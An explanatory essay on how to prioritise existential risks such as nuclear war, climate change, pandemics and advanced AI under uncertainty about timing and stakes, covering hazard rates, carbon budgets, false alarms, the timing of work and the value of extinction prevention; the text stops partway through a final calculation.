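# Prioritising existential risks under uncertainty: time remaining, stakes and false alarms

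## What does it mean to say how much time is left and what is at risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The candidates researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. People who want to reduce these risks have limited money and attention, so they must decide which danger to work on first and how strongly to warn about it. They usually decide without knowing when the danger would arrive or how much it would destroy.

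An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes because its damage is permanent. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed a conventional world war as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from it. Extinction is the obvious case of permanent loss, but in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom added three others: humanity survives but never reaches its full technological capability, reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves gives examples, such as a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She also points out that extinction counts only if it is premature, since the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity in any case.

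The definition leaves room for dispute about particular dangers. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* denies that nuclear war is an existential risk, while Greaves lists as an example a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. The disagreement is largely about whether the survivors would rebuild.

### Four claims inside one warning

The claim "We have ten years to prevent a catastrophe" combines four quantities. The first is the probability that the event happens within a stated period. The second is when it would happen, which forecasters express as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when a dangerous event or capability arrives. The third is the stakes, or what the event would destroy, counted in lives, welfare or future prospects. The fourth is how much action can lower the probability, delay the arrival or reduce the loss.

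Events with no track record have no observed frequency to use as their probability. Bostrom instead treats probability as the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the available evidence. In this sense, a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there, even if the cave is in fact empty.

The stakes depend on values as well as facts. Bostrom splits them into scope (how many people, over how many generations) and severity (how badly the event affects each of them). Greaves notes that it is easy to conclude that extinction is bad if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but much harder on some other theories, such as those that give strong priority to reducing suffering.

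A risk can have high stakes even if no one can do anything about it. Bostrom mentions a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical collapse in the basic state of space that could already be spreading towards Earth from a remote galaxy. It would destroy everything, and no known action would change its probability.

Arguments about priorities often depend far more on one quantity than on the others. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that superintelligent AI could pose extreme risks but judges its arrival remote, and concludes that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. That conclusion depends mostly on the late arrival, which the commentary supported partly by claiming that AI agents were nowhere near conducting AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. This support has weakened.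 The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision and by a measure that used Anthropic's own models as raters. A reader who accepts this figure has reason to reconsider the arrival date, and therefore the ranking of priorities, but not the estimate of the stakes.

### Three shapes of "time left"

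The year-2000 computer problem had a fixed date. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers expected them to read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or maintenance intervals. The engineers knew exactly when the year would change, but not how many systems would fail or how badly. They could not move the date, so what mattered was how much they could repair before it. The outcome was mild, but that did not show how much of the danger their repairs had removed.

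A carbon budget is different because human activity determines how quickly the threshold approaches. The budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. Scientists can calculate it because long-term warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 ever emitted. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) calculate it for 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and they expect pollutants other than CO2 to add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. Emissions since then, plus a small correction for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, use up about 220 billion. They report 130 billion tonnes remaining from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying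 below the threshold (the rounded inputs give 140). At 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last a little over three years.

The three-year figure is the remaining carbon budget, 130 billion tonnes of CO2, divided by annual emissions, which people can change. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that cutting emissions slows the countdown, reaching net zero stops it, and removing CO2 from the air turns it back. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the budget would just cover a decline lasting about six years.

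The time left also depends on which warming threshold one picks. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the same estimates, gives about 12 years for 1.7 °C and 24 years for 2 °C, all counted from the start of 2027.

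Revisions to the carbon budget can change the estimated time left as much as emissions do. Cosmos' *Three years until we reach 1.5°C global warming, scientists warn* reported the previous year's estimate from the same scientific series as Forster and colleagues, which was 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025, or just over three years. After another year of emissions, the stated time left was the same, so re-estimation must have added back roughly what the year had used. Forster and colleagues add that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on cuts in other pollutants, a margin larger than the budget itself. They expect warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, which they distinguish from the date the budget runs out. Asayama and colleagues expect the damage to be mostly gradual and intermittent, and passing 1.5 °C would not in itself be an existential catastrophe.

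Accidental nuclear war has no set date and no visible threshold. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the chance that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm in its early-warning system for an attack. It combines fault trees, which map the failures that together lead to disaster, with Poisson processes, in which events occur at random at some average rate. The natural measure of such a danger is its hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet.

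If the hazard rate is a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.99. The chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The rest of this table uses the same formula with other rates.

| Yearly hazard | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
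| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | about 3,470 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 138 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 34 |

The 69 years in the third row is a median wait, not a deadline. If 50 years pass without a war and the hazard is still 1%, war is no more or less likely than it was at the start. The chance of war in the next ten years is again 9.6%, and the median wait is again 69 years.

The first two rows use the ends of a range that the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated in 2008 by considering only one way nuclear deterrence could fail. The range is wide, and he later conceded that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%. But he maintains that rough upper and lower bounds are possible and are enough for a decision. He would consider a risk of one in 100 million a year acceptable. At 1% a year, he calculates, a child born today has a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war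 over a lifetime of about 85 years.

Doubt about the rate changes the chance of war within a century. If a forecaster gives equal credence to 0.1% and 1.9% a year, which average 1%, she should put that chance at 47%, well below the 63% in the table. A century of peace should then raise her credence in the lower rate from 50% to 86%, because peace would be much more likely at that rate. The constant rate is also a simplification, since real hazards rise in a crisis and fall after it.

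### Reading a timeline

People tend to reduce a timeline to one year, such as the median or the mode. The median is the year by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. The tails are the smaller probabilities of a very early or very late arrival.

With a steady 1% annual hazard, the mode is always the coming year. That year has a 1% chance of war, the year after has 0.99% because war must not have happened already, and each later year has slightly less. Counting from 2026, the median is about 2095, so two people who agree on the hazard could give dates almost seventy years apart if one quotes the mode and the other the median. There is also a 37% chance that the next hundred years pass without a war.

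Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive usually have a different shape, with a peak and a long late tail. A hypothetical forecast for a dangerous capability might give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, a most likely year of 2034, a median of 2045 and a 20% chance of arrival after 2100 or never. Emergency planners should look at the 10% chance by 2030. The median can help a funder estimate how long a research programme may have to run, and the late tail is a reason not to spend everything now.

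Some dangers have no median date. Bostrom reported in 2012 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk for this century at 10–20%. On that estimate, the probability stays below 50% throughout the century, and a forecaster can name a median year only by assuming that the catastrophe happens. Listeners who miss that assumption will think the forecaster expects a catastrophe around that year.

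Reports of a range can also leave out its later end. The UN's climate panel wrote in 2018 that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, and headlines presented the early end of that range as a 12-year deadline. Even a full distribution can mislead if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

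A warning reduces a range of probabilities to a yes or a no. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* lists the four possible results for floods. A hit is a warning followed by a flood, a false alarm is a warning with no flood, and a missed alarm is a flood with no warning. The fourth result is correct silence, when there is neither a warning nor a flood.

Meteorologists still teach these categories with the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley issued in the United States in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, from an Australian weather research centre, gives his results:

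| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 23 missed alarms | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that he could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. When events are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a forecaster, because most of the score comes from correctly predicting that nothing will happen.

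Two other measures have confusingly similar names. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are not followed by the event (72 of Finley's 100, or 72%). The false alarm rate, as EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* defines it, is the share of non-events for which someone issued a warning (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). Specialists mix them up too. *False alarms and close calls* gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but that figure was the share of warnings with no tornado, which is the false alarm ratio. The correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), reports that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals had used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

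The public experiences the ratio of false alarms to correct warnings, and for rare events that ratio can be high even when the detector is good. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a detector might catch every real case and give a false alarm in only 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, we would expect 10 correct warnings and about 50 false alarms, so roughly five in six warnings would be false.

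The table also assumes that a warning doesn't affect whether the event happens. Finley could not stop a tornado, but a programmer who is warned about faulty software can repair it before it fails. The warning then counts as a false alarm because the repair prevented the failure.

Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf illustrates how repeated false alarms might make people stop responding to warnings. A shepherd boy amused himself by shouting that a wolf was attacking his flock, and the villagers who ran to help found no wolf. When a wolf really came, they ignored his shouts and it killed the sheep.

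The cry-wolf effect occurs when fewer people take protective action because false alarms have reduced their trust in the warner. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response caused by the number of alarms, whether or not they are false. If wolves had really come every night for a year, the villagers in the fable would still have believed the boy but might have responded more slowly. Better accuracy should help to restore trust, but it does little for people worn down by hundreds of accurate alarms. The boy was also lying, whereas most forecasters make honest mistakes, and *False alarms and close calls* questions the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond. An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying the share of alarms that are false while keeping the total number constant, or by varying the number while keeping the share constant.

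## How should the time remaining change what is done first?

The time remaining matters for priorities mainly because a slow project has its full effect only if people finish it before the danger arrives. A government could fill a warehouse with protective masks in a year, but a treaty on dangerous pathogen research might take ten years to negotiate and ratify. If a severe pandemic came in three years, only the masks would help.

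Risks also differ in when they are likely to do harm. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts climate change, whose effects are likely to be moderate in the near term but could be large later, with asteroid strikes, which are about equally likely at any time. Even for a single risk, the right work can depend on when the damage would happen. If climate change does great damage in the next ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback in the climate rather than the slow build-up of emissions. Preparing for that case means looking for such feedbacks, which is different work from cutting emissions.

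### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another risk was more serious, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have used that knowledge to choose what to work on.

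Other kinds of work also gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, because an early correction improves every later year. Ord argues that self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation more efficient, is also better done early because people then have longer to use what they gain. Growth can be worth even more. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred extra hours of work if the recruits bring in others. But recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

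Early work also helps when a problem has serial depth, meaning that people must finish each stage before starting the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. If research on a danger has many stages, extra staff at the end may not make up for a late start. Ord is less certain of this factor than of the others, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend more of their early effort on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. He offered these figures as rough judgements, without data. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible at all, or that gives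 the subject enough standing to attract other academics.

Ord's 2014 advice depended on how much time was left. He was working from a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. The two dates are for different thresholds, but the time left has more than halved, which makes recruitment much less productive. If recruitment expands a movement by 20% a year, an hour spent on it becomes about 114 hours of work after 26 years but only about nine after 12. His plan also set aside "the next decade" for preparatory work, and that decade is over. By his reasoning, direct research should now take a larger share of the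 effort.

### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt gave another reason to do specific research early. If AI arrives in ten years, almost all the work on its dangers will have to come from people who are already in the field or about to join it, whereas many others will have contributed if it arrives in 50. An extra year of work now should therefore achieve more if AI arrives early, provided that each additional year of work adds less than the one before.

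He modelled this for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. The effort such a problem needs could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so he assumed that each doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total effort *x*, and the effect of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*. A year of research added to a total of 100 years therefore raises that chance ten times as much as a year added to a total of 1,000.

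Cotton-Barratt compared two problems: making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years (S, for soon), and making it safe if that takes 20 to 70 years (L, for later). The relative value of a little extra work on each is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is all the work people will do on it before they need the solution. The last fraction has L on top because extra work is worth less on a problem that will get a lot of work anyway.

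He then asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, despite the soon scenario's lower probability.

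That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a model with the opposite assumption, in which existing work on each problem leads to more work and the total grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date, and with logarithmic returns that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is in ten years or fifty. Besides the probabilities, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had, because one extra unit is a larger percentage of a small total. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much work. Since 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, the later problem now comes out ahead by a factor of about 1.5.

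He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the soon scenarios might be getting too little attention. Even these conclusions depend on respondents' answers, which varied enormously. The model without growth gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest, although no single respondent may have given either set of answers.

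The result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the value of an extra unit fell only with the square root of the total, a tenfold difference in resources would count for a factor of 3.2 instead of 10, and the soon problem's threefold advantage would almost disappear. His probabilities are also out of date, because forecasters now give AI a much better chance of arriving by 2035, when his "soon" window closes, than they did in 2015.

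### Two projects and the value of a better forecast

The arithmetic is simpler for a single team that must pick one project. Suppose Project A takes less than a year and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points whenever the danger comes. Project B takes ten years and cuts the risk by 4 points, but achieves nothing if the danger arrives first. If *p* is the chance that the danger arrives within ten years, A is worth 2 points and B is worth 4 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 50%.

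| Chance of arrival within ten years | Value of A (points) | Value of B (points) | Better choice | Value of knowing for certain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | B | 0.4 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.4 | B | 0.8 |
| 45% | 2.0 | 2.2 | B | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | tie | 1.0 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 1.8 | A | 0.9 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.8 | A | 0.4 |

If a forecaster doubles the chance of an early arrival from 20% to 40%, the team should still choose B, but a smaller rise from 45% to 55% should make the team switch. The value of *p* at which the team should switch depends on how much better the slow project is. If B cut the risk by 6 points, the team should stay with it until *p* passed 67%. If B cut the risk by 2.5 points, the team should switch at 20%.

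The last column shows the value of learning for certain, before choosing, whether the danger will come early. With *p* at 20%, a team that knew this would pick A in the 20% of cases where the danger comes early and B in the rest, averaging 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 points. Choosing B without knowing this averages 3.2, so the knowledge is worth 0.4 points. It is worth most at 50%, where the team would otherwise have no reason to prefer either project.

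Real forecasting research gives weaker evidence than that. Suppose a study would move the team's estimate from 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. The team would choose B in both cases, so the study has no value for this decision. Now suppose the estimate starts at 45% and the study would move it to either 35% or 55%, again with equal chances. At 35% the team keeps B, worth 2.6 points, and at 55% it switches to A, worth 2.0. The average is 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 without the study. The team should therefore commission the study only if spending the money and delaying the decision would lose less than 0.1 points.

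The same example shows why regret is a poor guide. If the team picks B and the danger comes early, it has lost the 2 points that A would have given. If it picks A and the danger comes late, it has lost the extra 2 points from B. Someone who only wants to keep her worst regret small has no reason to prefer either project, even if the chance of early arrival is 1%. The summary of a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, includes choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact in its list of mistakes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

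### Should people act as if time is short?

Many people in AI safety give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 blog post, cites two arguments for this from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Early scenarios are more neglected, because if AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will have joined the effort. They are also easier to plan for, because the companies, politicians and techniques that matter will probably be the ones people already know about.

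The post applies these arguments to a choice between starting a policy job in January 2027 and doing a two-year master's degree first. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only the years before it count, the two options tie, because seven ordinary years equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. But people will make important decisions about AI both before and after any one arrival date. Greenblatt's rough guess is that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. With these weights, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to 2036, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

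*Timelines to what?* then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because they are neglected and easier to plan for, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. After the weights are rescaled to 100, the job scores 87 and the degree about 60. A much smaller adjustment would also have put the job ahead, since it overtakes the degree once the early years count for more than 1.2 times their original weight. The author concedes that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

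Preparing for AI to come early may also waste little effort if it comes late. One commenter on the forum copy of *Broad timelines*, Ord's 2026 essay, argues that work aimed at early scenarios usually remains useful in later ones, while work designed for later scenarios helps less if AI comes early. If AI comes late, people will have time to deal with that case when they know more.

Some work for late scenarios cannot wait, however. If the danger comes in 15 years, a team must begin Project B within the next five. Suppose each year the chance of arrival in the next ten years is still 55%, as it would be with a constant hazard rate. A team that chooses again each January will pick something like A every time and never begin B. A community of several teams can avoid this, because quick projects have diminishing returns too. If one team is already doing A and a second could cut the risk by only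 one more point in the same way, the second should start B, which is still worth 1.8 points.

Emergency effort also uses up people and money. Suppose a team produces 50% more than normal for two years, then only half its normal output because staff are exhausted or have left. It will have done more than a steady team if the danger comes within four years, but less if it comes later. Similarly, a funder who spends the whole reserve on a two-year emergency has none left for year three. These numbers are invented, but anyone who recommends a sprint needs to estimate how much work can be done afterwards.

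Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and are close to betting on one, though he admits that nobody can easily see everything they are working on. He applies the calculation for Project B to writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

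Ord also draws on his own career. In 2009 he helped to found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and people working on the largest risks now tell him that it inspired them. Both are successes that he picked himself, so they show that slow projects can work but not how often they do.

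Another reply to *Broad timelines* disputes the claim that specialists have hedged enough. It argues that they put too much work into alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and too little into delaying AI. It also argues that most research on AI's other dangers depends on having time to use the results, and so fails if AI comes early.

A long wait also changes which plans make sense. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead AI, and public opinion about it may be much stronger. He therefore suggests relying less on plans that fit today's politics and considering ideas that would fail now. Greenblatt uses the same uncertainty to argue for working on the near future, where plans can be more precise. Both arguments follow from nearsightedness. As the date gets later, detailed plans become less valuable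 and flexible resources such as money, skills and trusted institutions become more valuable.

The right balance also depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good someone could do in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is. For work on preventing an AI takeover, the good done is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Two researchers estimated that this future would be better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, one by 29% and the other by 54%. By the larger estimate, someone who could cut the takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should favour the 2027 world only if she could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there.

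Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. Funders probably do not, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, and because more time would let the effective altruism community grow. At its historical rate of 10–25% a year, it would be two to six times larger after eight years. For work on making the future better after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours the latest dates. The estimates behind these views are very uncertain. The two researchers' absolute scores for the 2027 world differed almost fivefold, and they say redoing the estimates on another day could easily change which date came out best.

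### When a new forecast should change the plan

Some projects are the best choice whenever the danger arrives. If a Project C took under a year and cut the risk by 5 points, the team should choose it over both A and B at every value of *p*, and would not need forecasts to decide. Many disagreements about whether a danger is six or nine years away don't affect what the people involved should do next.

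*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* argues that knowing in advance when an AI capability will arrive has only limited value. It draws on David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology, which is that acting early means acting with little information, but waiting makes things harder to change. Collingridge's answer was to act in steps that people can reverse. If steps can be reversed, a wrong date does less harm, so a better forecast is less valuable. Reversible steps help less with projects like B, where a team that changes course in year six may lose all its work.

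None of this justifies waiting for the uncertainty to clear. Ord expects it to last until AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be left. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. In the 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that governments should hedge against early AI while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

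Timelines can also matter for policy even when they don't affect anyone's choice of project. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* notes that even people fairly sceptical of existential risk from AI now often expect AGI within ten years. Its author suspects that the remaining disagreement about the size of the risk, and what governments should do about it, is still mostly about timelines.

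Funders have more reason than a single team to follow small changes in a forecast, because they can move money a little at a time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. In a simpler case, a funder has $100 million to divide between work that helps only if the danger comes early and work that helps only if it comes late. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns and no other donors, the funder should divide the money in proportion to the probabilities. If the chance of early arrival rises from 20% to 40%, early work should get $40 million instead of $20 million, although the same rise made no difference to the team choosing between A and B.

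The split also depends on how much others will spend later. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20% and future donors will add $100 million to the late problem. The funder should then treat the two sums as one budget of $200 million and spend 20% of it, or $40 million, on early work. If future donors will add $400 million, the funder should spend its entire $100 million on early work and leave late work to them, even though late arrival is more likely.

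## How much should the size of what is at risk count?

Suppose a government can remove one of two dangers. A new strain of flu has a 10% chance of killing 1% of humanity this century, and an engineered pathogen has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, both dangers carry 8.2 million expected deaths (10% of 82 million for the flu, and 0.1% of 8.2 billion for the pathogen). If only people alive today count, the government should remove whichever danger is cheaper to remove. If future people count as well, the pathogen is worse, because survivors of the flu could have descendants.

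The size of the stakes matters when people choose between dangers or decide how much to spend in total. It doesn't help a team choose between a quick and a slow project against the same danger, since doubling the stakes doubles the value of both.

### What extinction would take away

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. He thought going from 99% to 100% was a far greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and going to 100% would kill another 82 million. His comparison assumes that the survivors could rebuild. If they could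 not, the 99% war would also destroy most of humanity's future.

Bostrom calculated that that future would contain 10¹⁶ lives if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, the pathogen threatens 10¹³ lives in expectation, over a million times as many as the flu.

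This conclusion depends on several moral premises. Bostrom assumes that most lives are worth living and that two equally good lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person would have existed anyway.

Economists often give future benefits less weight the later they come. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a billion years are worth about as much as 100 years at full value. Many philosophers reply that someone's suffering or happiness doesn't matter less just because it happens later.

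Others reject the premise about who counts and hold a "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to bring extra happy people into existence. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that, on this view, extinction would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life. He considered this comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else. The stakes rise again if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, but they would then also have a reason to reach that future sooner, since they could die of old age before it comes.

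For someone who counts all future people equally, reducing existential risk matters much more than developing technology quickly. Bostrom estimated that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second that it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. He still concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is ten million.

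Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on adding up lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the shared human project of building a better society, seeking knowledge and developing the arts. People who are unsure what is valuable also have a reason to keep humanity going, because later generations may understand value better. These arguments support giving extinction extra weight, but they don't show that the pathogen is a million times worse than the flu.

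### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's figure also depends on the factual premise that humanity will have a very long future if it avoids extinction now. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this premise in *High risk, low reward*, while granting the moral premises for the sake of argument.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, which Thorstad at first assumes never changes. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If each century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

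v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

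fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the people who survive this century are also less likely to survive the next ones.

Reducing this century's risk can therefore gain at most *v*. Even 10% of *v* is a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives. But very small reductions are no longer enormously valuable. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

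The same model can rank the flu and the pathogen. Removing the pathogen takes 0.1 percentage points off this century's extinction risk, which is worth 0.001 × *v*/*r*. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, this is 0.005*v*. The flu has a 10% chance of destroying 1% of the century's value, so removing it is worth at most 0.001*v*, assuming that the population recovers afterwards. The pathogen is therefore at least five times as important as the flu. If the total risk is only 0.1% a century, so that the pathogen is this century's only extinction risk, it is about a thousand times as important. In this model, people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to prioritise preventing extinction over preventing other disasters.

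Thorstad gets similar results when he relaxes his assumptions. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50*v* when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.5*v* when it is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 49,950*v* and 4.5*v*. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only 0.56*v* at a risk of 20%.

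A reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that the constant risk may be much lower than he supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern estimated it at 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought was at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and at a tenth of that rate about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect the average, 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower estimate of risk.

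Even 5,500 years is a tiny fraction of a billion. For humanity to expect a billion more years at a constant risk, that risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. Yet Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for this century as typical. Anyone who accepts both an estimate like that and a billion-year future must believe that the risk will fall enormously. In a later article, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes puts the value of reducing risk well below the leading estimates.

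### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. In his account, a civilisation that survives this period becomes much safer.

*High risk, low reward* models this as *N* centuries at a high risk *r*, followed by a lower risk *s* in every later century. A safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

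fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large. Thorstad calculated the total for a 10% cut in a 20% risk:

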